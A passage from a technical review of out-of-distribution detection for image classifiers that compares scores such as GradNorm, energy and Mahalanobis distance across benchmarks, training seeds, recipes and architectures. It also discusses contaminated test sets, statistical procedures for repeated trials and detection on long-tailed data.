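Network size may explain the difference between the CIFAR results. ResNet-20 is much smaller than ResNet-18, and Huang and colleagues found that GradNorm got worse on wider ImageNet networks. Nobody has isolated the effect of size on CIFAR, though, and the papers also use different training recipes. A published CIFAR result for GradNorm is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work on another CIFAR network.

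OpenOOD's two ImageNet benchmarks, with 200 and 1,000 classes, use the same sets of unfamiliar images. GradNorm's near-OOD AUROC was almost the same on both, while the AUROC of softmax confidence was more than seven percentage points lower with 1,000 classes. GradNorm therefore ranks better on ImageNet-1K partly because other scores did worse there. This is consistent with GradNorm's tolerance of familiar images that fall between similar classes. But the networks also differ, so the number of classes may not be the only reason.

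### Unfamiliar sets that contain known classes

For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked 400 random pictures from each of a dozen out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet-1K. They counted a picture as known if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases.

| Test set | Pictures with a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
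| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from overlap between the class lists. For example, Places has a class called "hayfield" and ImageNet has one called "hay". Others come from individual pictures, such as a "striped" texture that is a picture of a zebra. ResNet-50 confidently labeled images in ImageNet-O, the collection from *Natural Adversarial Examples*, and about a fifth of those labels may have had some justification.

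Out-of-distribution test images that mistakenly contain a known class count against the better detector. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer confidently and correctly identified the pole, a known class, but the benchmark counted this as an error because the image was supposed to be unfamiliar. The weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole and had low confidence, so the benchmark counted the image as correctly detected.

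If a detector accepted 95% of the known-class pictures in Places, as it does for ordinary ImageNet pictures, its FPR95 there would be at least 56.5%, even if it rejected every unfamiliar scene. GradNorm's 2021 FPR95 of 60.86% on Places is therefore a poor measure of how many unfamiliar scenes it accepted.

Detectors can get below 56.5% only by rejecting known objects. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large pretrained transformer. The best FPR95 was 25.3% on all of Places and 9.2% on the 153 pictures that remained after Bitterwolf and colleagues cleaned their sample. Together with the 59.5%, these figures imply that the best detector on the full set accepted only about a third of the pictures with known classes. A detector that accepted more of them would have scored worse. Across eleven test sets, cleaning lowered the average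 best FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to avoid this problem. They chose 64 classes that were difficult, varied and clearly outside ImageNet-1K, then inspected every picture themselves. A program showed the five most likely ImageNet classes beside each picture to remind them what to look for. They removed a picture if an object from any ImageNet class was even partly visible, or if they couldn't decide. They also ruled out anything that an ImageNet class name could cover. The Latin name of ImageNet's orangutan class refers only to the Bornean species, but the common name also covers the Sumatran one, so they didn't count Sumatran orangutans as out-of-distribution.

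NINCO is divided into classes, so it shows which kinds of unfamiliar images a detector misses. In the comparison by Bitterwolf and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained vision transformer had the lowest average FPR95. It still accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often classified as sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which they classified as bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting results for each class because an average can hide such failures.

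They also made 17 sets of simple artificial images, such as plain black or white pictures, that any detector should reject. The Mahalanobis distance that did best on the vision transformer accepted every black, white and gray image on a ConvNeXt, while softmax confidence rejected all of them on both networks. These tests take little effort and are worth running before deployment, because a camera fault can easily produce a black image.

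ImageNet-OOD, a larger hand-checked set, has 31,807 images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). OpenOOD averages its near-OOD results for ImageNet over NINCO and SSB-hard, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found known classes in two out of five SSB-hard images. Those averages are therefore partly contaminated, and the results for NINCO alone are more reliable.

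### Fi-ImageNet-1k

Rozumnyi and colleagues looked for unfamiliar images inside ImageNet itself. Some of its validation images are mislabeled and show something outside the 1,000 classes. For example, one labeled as an electric ray shows a Denison barb, a small fish. The ReImageNet project had already relabeled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class.

Two annotators examined each of these pictures separately. They had a description written by the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the known classes most similar to the picture according to a vision-language model, and the classes that earlier annotators had often confused with the original label. A third annotator joined them when they disagreed. The annotators accepted a picture only if they could name what it showed and found no known class anywhere in it. This left 655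 unfamiliar pictures of 522 different things. Another 962 pictures showed a known class, and 980 remained unclear.

Pictures from another collection may differ from ImageNet in style or quality, and a detector can respond to that difference instead of to the unfamiliar class. The Fi-ImageNet-1k pictures avoid this problem because they went through the same collection process as the pictures of known classes. They are also unusually difficult, because people had already mistaken each of them for a known class. The results therefore measure performance on close lookalikes, and are a weaker guide to performance on the unfamiliar pictures a deployed classifier would typically receive.

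Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers. They did not test GradNorm, so its rank on this benchmark is unknown. The table gives FPR95, with familiar inputs as the positive class. The last column shows the lowest value among the 21 detectors.

| Classifier | Softmax confidence | Energy | Nearest neighbor | Plain Mahalanobis | Relative and normalized Mahalanobis | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
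| ResNet-50 | 85.8 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| SwinV2-B | 78.0 | 73.4 | 85.5 | 84.6 | 75.6 | 73.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.0 | 70.8 | 81.4 | 79.7 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.3 | 74.5 | 83.5 | 69.2 | 70.5 | 69.0 |
| DINOv2-g | 79.1 | 71.1 | 76.0 | 69.9 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 77.3 | 69.9 | 78.6 | 75.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| EVA02-L | 70.5 | 67.2 | 75.3 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| DINOv3-7B | 80.2 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 93.0 | 64.4 | 64.4 |

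The lowest FPR95 was 64.4%, so even the best combination accepted almost two thirds of the unfamiliar pictures. On NINCO, the best detector for EVA02-L accepted only 16.9%. A Mahalanobis-type score was the best detector on six of the eight classifiers and within 2.3 percentage points of the best on the other two. Most of its leads are small, though, and with only 655 pictures, chance can move an FPR95 by almost four percentage points. The benchmark is therefore too small to show whether the Mahalanobis score is really better than energy on ConvNeXt-B, for example.

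Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images with text, which can compare a picture with the names of unfamiliar things as well as with the known classes. The best FPR95 was 51.3% when a language model supplied the names of about 20 lookalikes for each known class, and 6.0% when the researchers supplied the true names of the unfamiliar things. No user has such a list, but the result suggests that the features of these models already separate most of the lookalikes from the known classes, and that the difficulty is knowing which names to compare a picture with.

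### How the Mahalanobis distance went from last to near the top

The Mahalanobis distance came last on average in 2021. Mislabeled test sets don't explain this, because its worst result that year was on iNaturalist, where only about one picture in forty shows a known class.

The version of the score matters more. Huang and colleagues used the original multi-layer method and tuned it on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool the classifier. Most of the good results on Fi-ImageNet-1k come from the normalized or relative versions. On the same ResNet-50 in OpenOOD, near-OOD AUROC was 55.44% for the plain distance and 76.99% for the relative one.

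How well a score works also depends on the classifier. In 2026, the plain distance was still worse than softmax confidence on ResNet-50, the only one of the eight classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K alone, but nine percentage points better on ViT-B/16, which had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Bitterwolf and colleagues likewise found that this kind of pretraining helped scores based on features, but that several other kinds gave disappointing detection despite high accuracy. Pretraining can't replace the correction to the score, however. On DINOv3-7B, by far the largest of the eight classifiers, the plain distance had an FPR95 of 93.0%, compared with 64.4% for the relative, normalized distance.

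The 2021 and 2026 results are therefore compatible. The plain distance is unlikely to work well on an older network trained only on ImageNet-1K. The relative, normalized version is worth testing on almost any network if labeled training images are available.

### Unfamiliarity as a matter of degree

Hand-checking assumes that each picture is either known or unfamiliar. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare deciding between the two to the sorites paradox, which asks how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. An African bush elephant has a different label from an African elephant but is hardly unfamiliar to a classifier that knows African elephants. Long, Zhang and colleagues propose measuring how far a picture is from the known classes instead of deciding whether it is outside them.

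Their measure uses CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. They trained a transformation that splits CLIP's features into a content half and a style half, using captions in which only the object or only the style changed. In each half, they then measured the distance from each ImageNet-21K picture to the nearest ImageNet-1K picture. Dividing the content and style distances into eight levels each gave 64 groups, which they used to test several scores on a ResNet-50.

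Most scores improved greatly as the content became less familiar. In a straight-line fit, AUROC rose by 6.64 percentage points per level for nearest neighbors and 5.59 for softmax confidence, but only 1.27 for GradNorm and 0.79 for RankFeat. The fitted increase from the first level to the eighth is about 39 points for softmax confidence and 9 for GradNorm.

Long and colleagues suspect that GradNorm and RankFeat respond to simple image properties that CLIP doesn't capture, but they didn't test this. OpenOOD's results seem to contradict this, since GradNorm's AUROC on ImageNet-1K was 17 percentage points higher for far-OOD than for near-OOD inputs. But OpenOOD's far-OOD images come from other collections, while Long and colleagues took all of theirs from ImageNet-21K. GradNorm may partly detect which collection an image comes from. A user can check this by testing GradNorm on unfamiliar classes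 photographed under the same conditions as the known ones.

GradNorm was also fairly insensitive to changes in style in this test. This agrees with the OpenOOD results, where adding corrupted and restyled pictures of known classes lowered GradNorm's near-OOD AUROC by about 10 percentage points, compared with 15 for softmax confidence.

The argument that being out-of-distribution is a matter of degree has merit. Even with five kinds of evidence, annotators for Fi-ImageNet-1k couldn't decide on 38% of the pictures they examined. Hand-checked benchmarks leave such cases out, so they don't measure how a detector handles them. But a distance measured by CLIP depends on what CLIP has learned, and a user still has to accept or flag each picture. To make that decision, the user often only needs to know whether any of the available labels is right.

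An attack can also change a classifier's answer without changing what the picture shows. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) compared their combined score with 15 others on ImageNet pictures altered by ten such attacks against four classifiers. GradNorm's average AUROC ranged from 47.04% to 53.13%, about the same as guessing. TriScore had the highest average on every classifier, from 62.11% to 72.04%.

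### From FPR95 to false alarms

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most flags are false alarms. GradNorm's average FPR95 in 2021 was 54.7%, meaning it missed 54.7% of unfamiliar inputs when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a detector catches about 45 of them and wrongly flags 495 familiar inputs, so about 8% of its flags are right.

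A better score helps less than one might expect, because the threshold fixes the number of false alarms.

| Detector | FPR95 | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest on Fi-ImageNet-1k | 64.4% | 36 | 495 | 7% |
| GradNorm in 2021 | 54.7% | 45 | 495 | 8% |
| EVA02-L on NINCO | 16.9% | 83 | 495 | 14% |
| Perfect at this threshold | 0% | 100 | 495 | 17% |

If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, the share of flags that are right is

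$$\frac{\pi\,(1-\mathrm{FPR95})}{\pi\,(1-\mathrm{FPR95}) + 0.05\,(1-\pi)} .$$

With 1,000 unfamiliar inputs instead of 100, the GradNorm detector would catch 453 and raise 450 false alarms, so about half of the inputs it flagged would be unfamiliar. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, the user has to lower the threshold to get fewer false alarms. In the case with 100 unfamiliar inputs, accepting 99% of familiar inputs instead of 95% would reduce false alarms from 495 to 99, but the detector would also miss more unfamiliar inputs. FPR95 doesn't show how many more, so a user who needs few false alarms should measure detection at the threshold they intend to use.

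## Repeating the comparison across training runs and models

Many of the comparisons so far use only one trained network. Training the same network again barely changes its accuracy, but it can change its out-of-distribution results enough to reverse a ranking of the scores.

Even on the same unfamiliar test images, results vary with the training seed, the training recipe and the architecture. The seed sets the network's starting weights and the order in which it receives the training images. The recipe includes the loss, the number of passes through the data and the ways of altering the images. The architecture is the network's design, such as ResNet-50. In tests that split one dataset into known and unknown classes, results also depend on which classes are chosen as known.

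### What a "plus or minus" covers

A result such as 71.5 ± 4.0 can give either a standard deviation or a standard error. For results $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with mean $\bar x$, these are

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt n} .$$

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report GradNorm's FPR95 on iNaturalist for five networks that differ only in the seed: 73.79%, 69.99%, 69.93%, 66.85% and 77.07%. The mean is 71.53%, with a standard deviation of 3.96 percentage points and a standard error of 1.77. The standard deviation is the relevant figure for someone about to train one network, because it measures how far a single network typically lies from the mean. The standard error measures how precisely the five networks determine the mean, and it is the only one of the two that shrinks as more networks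 are trained.

Neither number includes variation from anything that was held fixed. The 3.96 reflects changes in the seed, but not in the architecture, the training recipe or the choice of unfamiliar images. Little of it comes from the limited number of test images, because with 10,000 unfamiliar images, chance in which ones were drawn adds only about half a percentage point.

### Five networks that differ only in the seed

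The five networks are copies of DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network, trained on ImageNet-1K. Their accuracy ranged from 74.25% to 74.46%. Fang and colleagues tested six scores on them, using the same four unfamiliar datasets as the 2021 GradNorm experiment. All values in the table are FPR95, and the last two columns show averages over the four datasets.

| Score | iNaturalist, best to worst network | Average, one network | Average, four networks combined |
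|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 55.68 to 60.97 | 67.0 | 63.9 |
| ODIN | 50.56 to 58.13 | 57.2 | 52.8 |
| Energy | 52.86 to 60.92 | 56.2 | 50.7 |
| GradNorm | 66.85 to 77.07 | 71.7 | 67.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.43 to 93.31 | 78.4 | 71.8 |
| RankFeat | 46.58 to 84.70 | 55.4 | 37.7 |

RankFeat, which removes the strongest pattern from the feature grid, varied most between networks, and whether it beat energy on iNaturalist depended on the network. With the fifth network, RankFeat accepted 46.58% of the unfamiliar pictures and energy accepted 60.92%. With the fourth, RankFeat accepted 84.70% and energy 53.31%.

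The spread can be even larger on small images. Across ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance on iSUN, a set of scene pictures, ranged from 4.53% to 85.47%. We can therefore learn almost nothing from a single training run about how well that score works in that setting.

### The loss-landscape account and the gain from averaging

Fang and colleagues explain the variation by comparing the loss to a landscape, in which the weights determine the position and the loss is the height. Training moves the network downhill to a region where the loss on known images is low, and different seeds lead to different regions. Training does not use unfamiliar images, so the loss on them can be high in one of these regions and low in another. Plots of three networks show this pattern.

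The account helps explain the variation, but it doesn't predict which network will detect unfamiliar images well. It also doesn't explain why RankFeat's standard deviation on iNaturalist was four times that of the energy score.

Combining several networks reduces the dependence on any one of them. To compute the energy score, Fang and colleagues first average the networks' logits. For GradNorm, their method amounts to multiplying the average feature factor $U$ by the output factor $V$ of the averaged logits, apart from a constant. With four networks, average FPR95 fell by 4.5 percentage points for GradNorm, 5.6 for energy and 17.7 for RankFeat.

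Results also varied less between groups of four than between single networks, partly because any two groups of four drawn from five networks share at least three members.

Combining networks helped more when the team trained each one independently than when it made extra networks by slightly changing the weights of a trained one. The team's mathematical argument for averaging is weaker than this evidence because it assumes that the weights of all the networks point in nearly the same direction, in which case averaging would change almost nothing.

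Combining networks also takes a lot of computation. One DenseNet-121 took 61 hours to train on four GPUs, and four networks need four times the computation of one for every image. A single larger network may be better for GradNorm. Three DenseNet-121 networks together have about as many weights as one ResNet-50, but GradNorm's average FPR95 was 67.7% with the three and 63.4% with the ResNet-50. With Energy, the three networks did better, at 51.3% compared with 57.9% for the ResNet-50.

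### The DenseNet-121 reversal

Huang and colleagues also tested GradNorm on a DenseNet-121, where it clearly beat energy. But in Fang and colleagues' networks, energy had a lower FPR95 than GradNorm in all 20 combinations of network and dataset. The table compares the FPR95 values; those from Fang and colleagues are means over five networks.

| Unfamiliar dataset | Energy, Huang and colleagues | Energy, Fang and colleagues | GradNorm, Huang and colleagues | GradNorm, Fang and colleagues |
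|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 36.39 | 55.30 | 23.87 | 71.53 |
| SUN | 54.91 | 56.13 | 43.04 | 71.25 |
| Places | 59.98 | 62.17 | 53.92 | 78.96 |
| Textures | 53.87 | 51.36 | 43.16 | 65.24 |
| Average | 51.29 | 56.24 | 41.00 | 71.74 |

The seed is very unlikely to explain why the two tests disagree. GradNorm's average FPR95 was 14.6 to 17.2 percentage points higher than energy's on each of the five networks, whereas in the earlier test it was 10.3 points lower. The gap varied too little across the five to suggest that a sixth would reverse the order.

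The two papers differ in other ways. Huang and colleagues state that they resized all test images to 480 × 480 pixels, while Fang and colleagues used 224 × 224. Fang and colleagues trained their networks with PyTorch's official script for 90 passes through the data, in batches of 800 images. Huang and colleagues don't say how their DenseNet-121 was trained or where the weights came from. Any of these differences could matter, as could the code, but neither paper establishes a cause.

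On SUN, Places and Textures, energy differs by at most 2.5 percentage points between the papers, and softmax confidence and ODIN by at most 3, while GradNorm differs by 22 to 28. The networks' outputs therefore seem to behave much alike, which suggests that the GradNorm gap comes from the feature factor $U$ or the GradNorm code. On iNaturalist the other three scores also differ, by 10 to 19 points, so the features and code can't explain all the differences there.

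GradNorm was also weak on the ResNet-50 networks of Fang and colleagues, with an average AUROC of 83.87% on iNaturalist and 79.25% on Textures. In the OpenOOD benchmark, GradNorm averaged 90.25% with a ResNet-50 across iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. Fang's networks would have averaged only 87.7% across those three datasets even with a perfect result on OpenImage-O. This suggests that the cause of GradNorm's weak results isn't specific to DenseNet-121.

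The trained networks of Fang and colleagues are public, so anyone can test these explanations. Running the networks at both image sizes would show the effect of resizing. Computing $U$ and $V$ separately with the closed form would show which factor fails, and would also reveal a mistake in the code. Until someone runs these tests, the DenseNet-121 result from 2021 is poor evidence that GradNorm beats energy on that architecture.

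### Which classes count as known

Researchers in open-set recognition, who hold back some classes of a dataset as unfamiliar, usually average their results over at most five random splits. There are 210 ways to choose six known classes from a dataset of ten, and about $5 \times 10^{290}$ ways to choose 600 from ImageNet's 1,000.

In *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022) examined whether five trials are enough. They first trained 100 networks on each of five class splits of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The AUROC of softmax confidence varied between the splits, but also considerably within each split, where only the seed and the division into training and test images changed.

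They then ran 1,000 trials for each of several datasets of color images, drawing a new split and seed every time. They compared softmax confidence, ODIN and three other methods:

- Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant before softmax.
- OpenMax adds an "other" class to the output.
- Monte Carlo dropout averages the outputs of several runs with some features randomly switched off.

To imitate a typical paper, they drew five trials from the 1,000, noted which method had the best average, and repeated this 10,000 times. Five trials were too few to identify the best method reliably. ODIN, temperature scaling and OpenMax each had a substantial chance of coming first on every dataset, although ODIN usually had the best chance. In the most extreme case, on Tiny ImageNet with a precision-based measure that treats unfamiliar images as the positive class, each of the five methods won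 more than 15% of the time.

Kirchheim and colleagues also counted how many trials were needed to find a significant difference between two methods using Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread. Five or fewer trials were enough for only six pairings, and even 1,000 trials were not enough for several others.

These counts are probably too pessimistic for post-hoc scores. Welch's test treats the two sets of results as unrelated, but a researcher can compute both scores on the same network and compare them directly. A difference that 1,000 trials can't detect is also probably too small to matter. But adding trials until the test gives a significant result makes false findings more likely, because each extra test is another chance to find a difference by luck.

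A score that detects held-out classes well on average over many class splits may still detect other unfamiliar inputs poorly. In networks trained on part of CIFAR-100, softmax confidence detected house numbers more easily than the held-out CIFAR-100 classes, but random noise, which a faulty sensor could produce, tended to be harder to detect.

### Training recipes

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on the same ImageNet-1K images with different recipes. Some networks learned from images altered to fool the classifier (adversarial training), some learned from heavily edited or blended images, and some first learned to match different views of the same picture. For scores with adjustable settings, they chose new settings for each network using held-out familiar and unfamiliar images.

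The eight unfamiliar test sets fell into four categories. The near and far categories used the same datasets as OpenOOD. The extreme category contained handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and the synthetic category contained the simple artificial images made by Bitterwolf and colleagues.

In an analysis of variance, the category of unfamiliar images accounted for 34.22% of the variation in AUROC. The interaction between network and score accounted for 21.05%, more than either the network or the score alone.

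An interaction means that the difference between two scores depends on the network. If ReAct beats energy by five percentage points on every network, there is no interaction. If it wins by five points on half of the networks and loses by five on the other half, the two scores have the same average and differ only through the interaction. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near category, on which most scores struggled, the share of this interaction rose to 33.4%.

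The recipes don't account for all of that share. Each recipe is represented by one network, so the analysis can't separate the effect of the recipe from that of the seed. The DenseNet-121 results show that the seed alone can reverse the order of RankFeat and energy. Training each recipe several times would show how much the recipe contributes, but it would take much more compute.

Krumpl and colleagues also ranked the 21 scores on each network and averaged the ranks. SCALE had the best mean rank, 5.15, with a 95% interval from 4.08 to 6.22. GRAM, which uses statistics of the features from many layers, had a mean rank of 6.54 and a narrower interval, from 5.84 to 7.24. GradNorm was among the weaker scores overall, but it performed at or near its best on the network trained with the original, plain recipe. It is therefore likely to do worse on a network trained with a newer recipe than tests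 on plainly trained networks suggest.

SCALE, ASH and ReAct also did better with the plain recipe, although they ranked much higher. All three depend on the size of the strongest features, and newer recipes change those sizes. GRAM lost only 1.74 percentage points on average compared with the plain network, and fDBD, which measures distances to the boundaries between classes, lost 2.17.

Accuracy does not reliably predict how well a network detects unfamiliar images. Averaged over all scores, AUROC rose with accuracy up to the plain network's 76.19%, mostly because adversarial training had lowered both. Above that level, AUROC declined slightly as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.08. Training methods that blend images, such as MixUp and CutMix, raise accuracy but also compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, which makes known and unfamiliar images harder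 to tell apart.

Classification errors also affect some scores more than others. The AUROC of softmax confidence was 90.72% when the familiar images were correctly classified and 67.70% when they were misclassified. GRAM's AUROC was almost the same in both cases, at 89.67% and 89.66%. A training recipe that changes which images the network gets wrong can therefore shift the results of softmax confidence without affecting GRAM in the same way.

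Krumpl and colleagues recommend the scores that rank highest on established benchmarks for networks trained with a plain recipe. For networks trained with newer recipes or strong regularization, they suggest nearest neighbors, GRAM or the relative Mahalanobis distance. This advice is reasonable for ResNet-50, the only architecture in their main study.

### Training losses and architectures

A developer can easily change the loss used in training. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compares the usual cross-entropy loss with three others on ResNet-18. Triplet loss pulls images of the same class together and pushes other classes away. Prototype loss pulls each image toward a central point for its class, and average-precision loss trains the network to rank images of a class above images of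 other classes.

One study trained five networks for each loss on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and used Welch's t-tests to compare losses that had neighboring results. Cross-entropy gave the most consistent AUROC for both near- and far-OOD images, although other losses were competitive in some settings.

Each loss came with its own type of score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. For example, networks trained with triplet loss used the distance to the nearest training image, while those trained with cross-entropy used softmax confidence or a related measure of uncertainty. The result supports keeping cross-entropy as the default, but the study didn't include GradNorm.

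Changing the architecture can alter a ranking more than changing the seed. The table shows average FPR95 over the same four unfamiliar datasets for three architectures, including the vision transformer T2T-ViT-14. Fang and colleagues trained each architecture several times on ImageNet-1K.

| Score | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | T2T-ViT-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 67.0 | 67.1 | 60.4 |
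| Energy | 56.2 | 57.9 | 67.3 |
| RankFeat | 55.4 | 79.9 | 69.6 |
| GradNorm | 71.7 | 63.4 | Not reported |

The energy score beat softmax confidence by about ten percentage points on the two convolutional networks but lost by seven on the transformer. The transformer also had its own training recipe, so the architecture may not be the only cause of the reversal. Either way, repeating a test with new seeds doesn't show whether the better score will also be better on another type of network.

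### Choosing a score for a particular network

If the best score depends on the network, it would help to predict from the network which score will work best. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained five networks for most combinations of architecture and training method and compared 22 scores. They used rank tests to find groups of scores that were statistically tied for first place. They compared unfamiliar images only with familiar images that the network had classified correctly, so flagging ordinary classification errors did not improve a score's result.

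On a small convolutional network, energy and the largest logit were most often among the best scores when the unfamiliar images were close to the known classes. Scores that use distances or directions in the feature space did better relative to the others as the images became less similar to those classes. On a vision transformer, the best scores were often those that measure the error in reconstructing the feature vector from a few main directions. Which scores did best also changed with the training method.

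There are two reasons to discount the 55% to 80% improvement from the predictor, which shortlists scores using properties of the trained features. First, the shortlist contained about eight of the 22 scores, and the evaluation used only the best-performing one, which a user can't identify without unfamiliar images to test on. Second, a random shortlist of the same size achieved more than half of the improvement over the best fixed score, and it did about as well as the predictor on 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned vision transformers.

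Such a prediction can therefore reduce the number of scores to test, at least between similar convolutional networks, but it can't replace the test. The chosen score also has to suit the expected images, since the Mahalanobis distance gave uneven results in Wisell and Sekeh's tissue tests with SABRE.

### A procedure for repeated trials

The claim determines what to redraw in each trial.

| Claim | Redraw | Keep fixed |
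|---|---|---|
| The score works on this finished network | Familiar and unfamiliar test images | The network |
| It works for this recipe and architecture | The training seed | The known classes, recipe and architecture |
| It works for other sets of known classes | The class split and the seed | The recipe and architecture |
| It works for classifiers in general | Recipes and architectures, with several seeds for each | The test protocol |

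Someone who already has a network and won't retrain it needs only the first row. The variation between seeds gives them reason to distrust published rankings and to test the candidate scores on their own network, using several kinds of unfamiliar image. Tests on long-tailed data may also require resampling the training images, because results for a rare class can depend on only a few of them.

For a general claim, more seeds can't make up for having too few recipes. If results vary between recipes with standard deviation $\sigma_r$ and between seeds with $\sigma_s$, the standard error of the average over $R$ recipes with $K$ seeds each is

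$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{RK}} .$$

Suppose $\sigma_r$ is 8 percentage points and $\sigma_s$ is 4. Thirty networks from one recipe give a standard error of 8.0 points. Ten recipes with three seeds each reduce it to 2.6, and 30 recipes with one seed each reduce it to 1.6. The last design gives the most precise average, but separating the variation between recipes from the variation between seeds requires at least two seeds per recipe.

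The researcher should compute all scores on the same networks, so that one score's result can be subtracted from another's within each network. The differences below come from the DenseNet-121 results of Fang and colleagues and are in percentage points of FPR95, averaged over the four datasets. A negative value means the energy score did worse.

| Network | GradNorm minus energy | RankFeat minus energy |
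|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 15.2 | −10.0 |
| 3 | 14.6 | −2.1 |
| 4 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 17.2 | −14.3 |
| Mean | 15.5 | −0.8 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 11.9 |
| 95% interval for the mean | 14.2 to 16.8 | −15.6 to 13.9 |

Five networks are more than enough to show that energy beats GradNorm in this setting, but too few to show whether RankFeat beats energy. Taking the difference between energy and GradNorm within each network makes their comparison more precise, because a network that is hard for one score tends to be hard for the other. Treating the two sets of results as independent would make the standard error of the difference 2.5 times as large.

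Testing five networks on the four datasets gives 20 results but only five independent trials, because a network's results on different datasets tend to rise and fall together.

The necessary number of trials depends on the standard deviation of the differences, which a pilot test with about five networks can estimate roughly. The 95% interval extends on each side of the mean by

$$t_{n-1}\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n},$$

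where $s_d$ is that standard deviation and $t_{n-1}$ comes from the t-distribution. With three trials, the interval extends 2.5 standard deviations to each side. This falls to 1.2 with five trials, 0.7 with ten and 0.5 with twenty. To know the difference between RankFeat and energy to within five percentage points, a researcher would need about 25 networks. For GradNorm and energy, three would do.

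Before the main test, the researcher should fix the datasets, the settings of each score and the main measure, and should choose the number of trials once the pilot is done. With many scores, some differences will look significant by chance, so the significance tests need a correction for the number of comparisons. Alternatively, the researcher can report a group of tied winners, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier do.

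A useful report includes the result for every network and dataset, along with the mean, the standard deviation and the number of trials. It describes what changed between trials and gives the paired differences with their intervals. It also lists the source of the weights, the training recipe, the image size and the code version. For GradNorm, reporting $U$ and $V$ separately requires no extra computation and makes a conflict like the DenseNet-121 reversal much easier to trace.

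## How detectors fail on rare classes

Most of the networks discussed so far were trained on roughly equal numbers of images per class, but real collections are seldom so even. In long-tailed data, a few head classes have many training images and many tail classes have few. Detectors built on such data tend to flag images from tail classes as unfamiliar and to accept unfamiliar images as members of head classes.

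### Long-tailed versions of CIFAR and ImageNet

Researchers make long-tailed datasets by discarding training images from balanced ones. The test images of the known classes stay balanced. In the long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, class sizes shrink exponentially from the first class to the last, as *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes. The imbalance ratio $\rho$ is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. With $C$ classes numbered from 0, class $j$ keeps

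$$n_j = n_{\max}\,\rho^{-j/(C-1)}$$

images. The usual ratio is 100. If the largest CIFAR-10 class keeps all 5,000 of its images, the next has about 3,000, the fifth about 650 and the last 50. The total is about 12,400, a quarter of the original 50,000.

In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 85.86% on CIFAR-10 to 72.28% on the long-tailed version, CIFAR-10-LT. Classification accuracy fell from 93.45% to 72.34%. CIFAR-10-LT is smaller than CIFAR-10 as well as less balanced, so part of each drop probably comes from having fewer images.

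For ImageNet, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, drew class sizes from a Pareto distribution. A class at position $x$ on the curve gets a number of images proportional to

$$\frac{1}{x^{a+1}},$$

where $a$ is the tail index. A class at position 1 has 8 times as many images as a class at position 2 if $a$ is 2, and 512 times as many if $a$ is 8. A higher tail index therefore means more imbalance. Other papers use a different long-tailed ImageNet and different unfamiliar images, so their results are not comparable with these.

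### The two errors

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, counted the errors of three detectors on CIFAR-10-LT, all trained with extra outlier images. They set each threshold to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, then recorded the true class of every familiar image each detector flagged and the predicted class of every unfamiliar image it accepted.

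The familiar images that the detectors wrongly flagged tended to come from tail classes, and the unfamiliar images that they missed tended to be classified as head classes. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class, so the extra errors in the tail can't be due to tail classes having more images. The predicted classes were spread almost evenly among the unfamiliar images that the detectors caught, so the preference for head classes was specific to the missed images.

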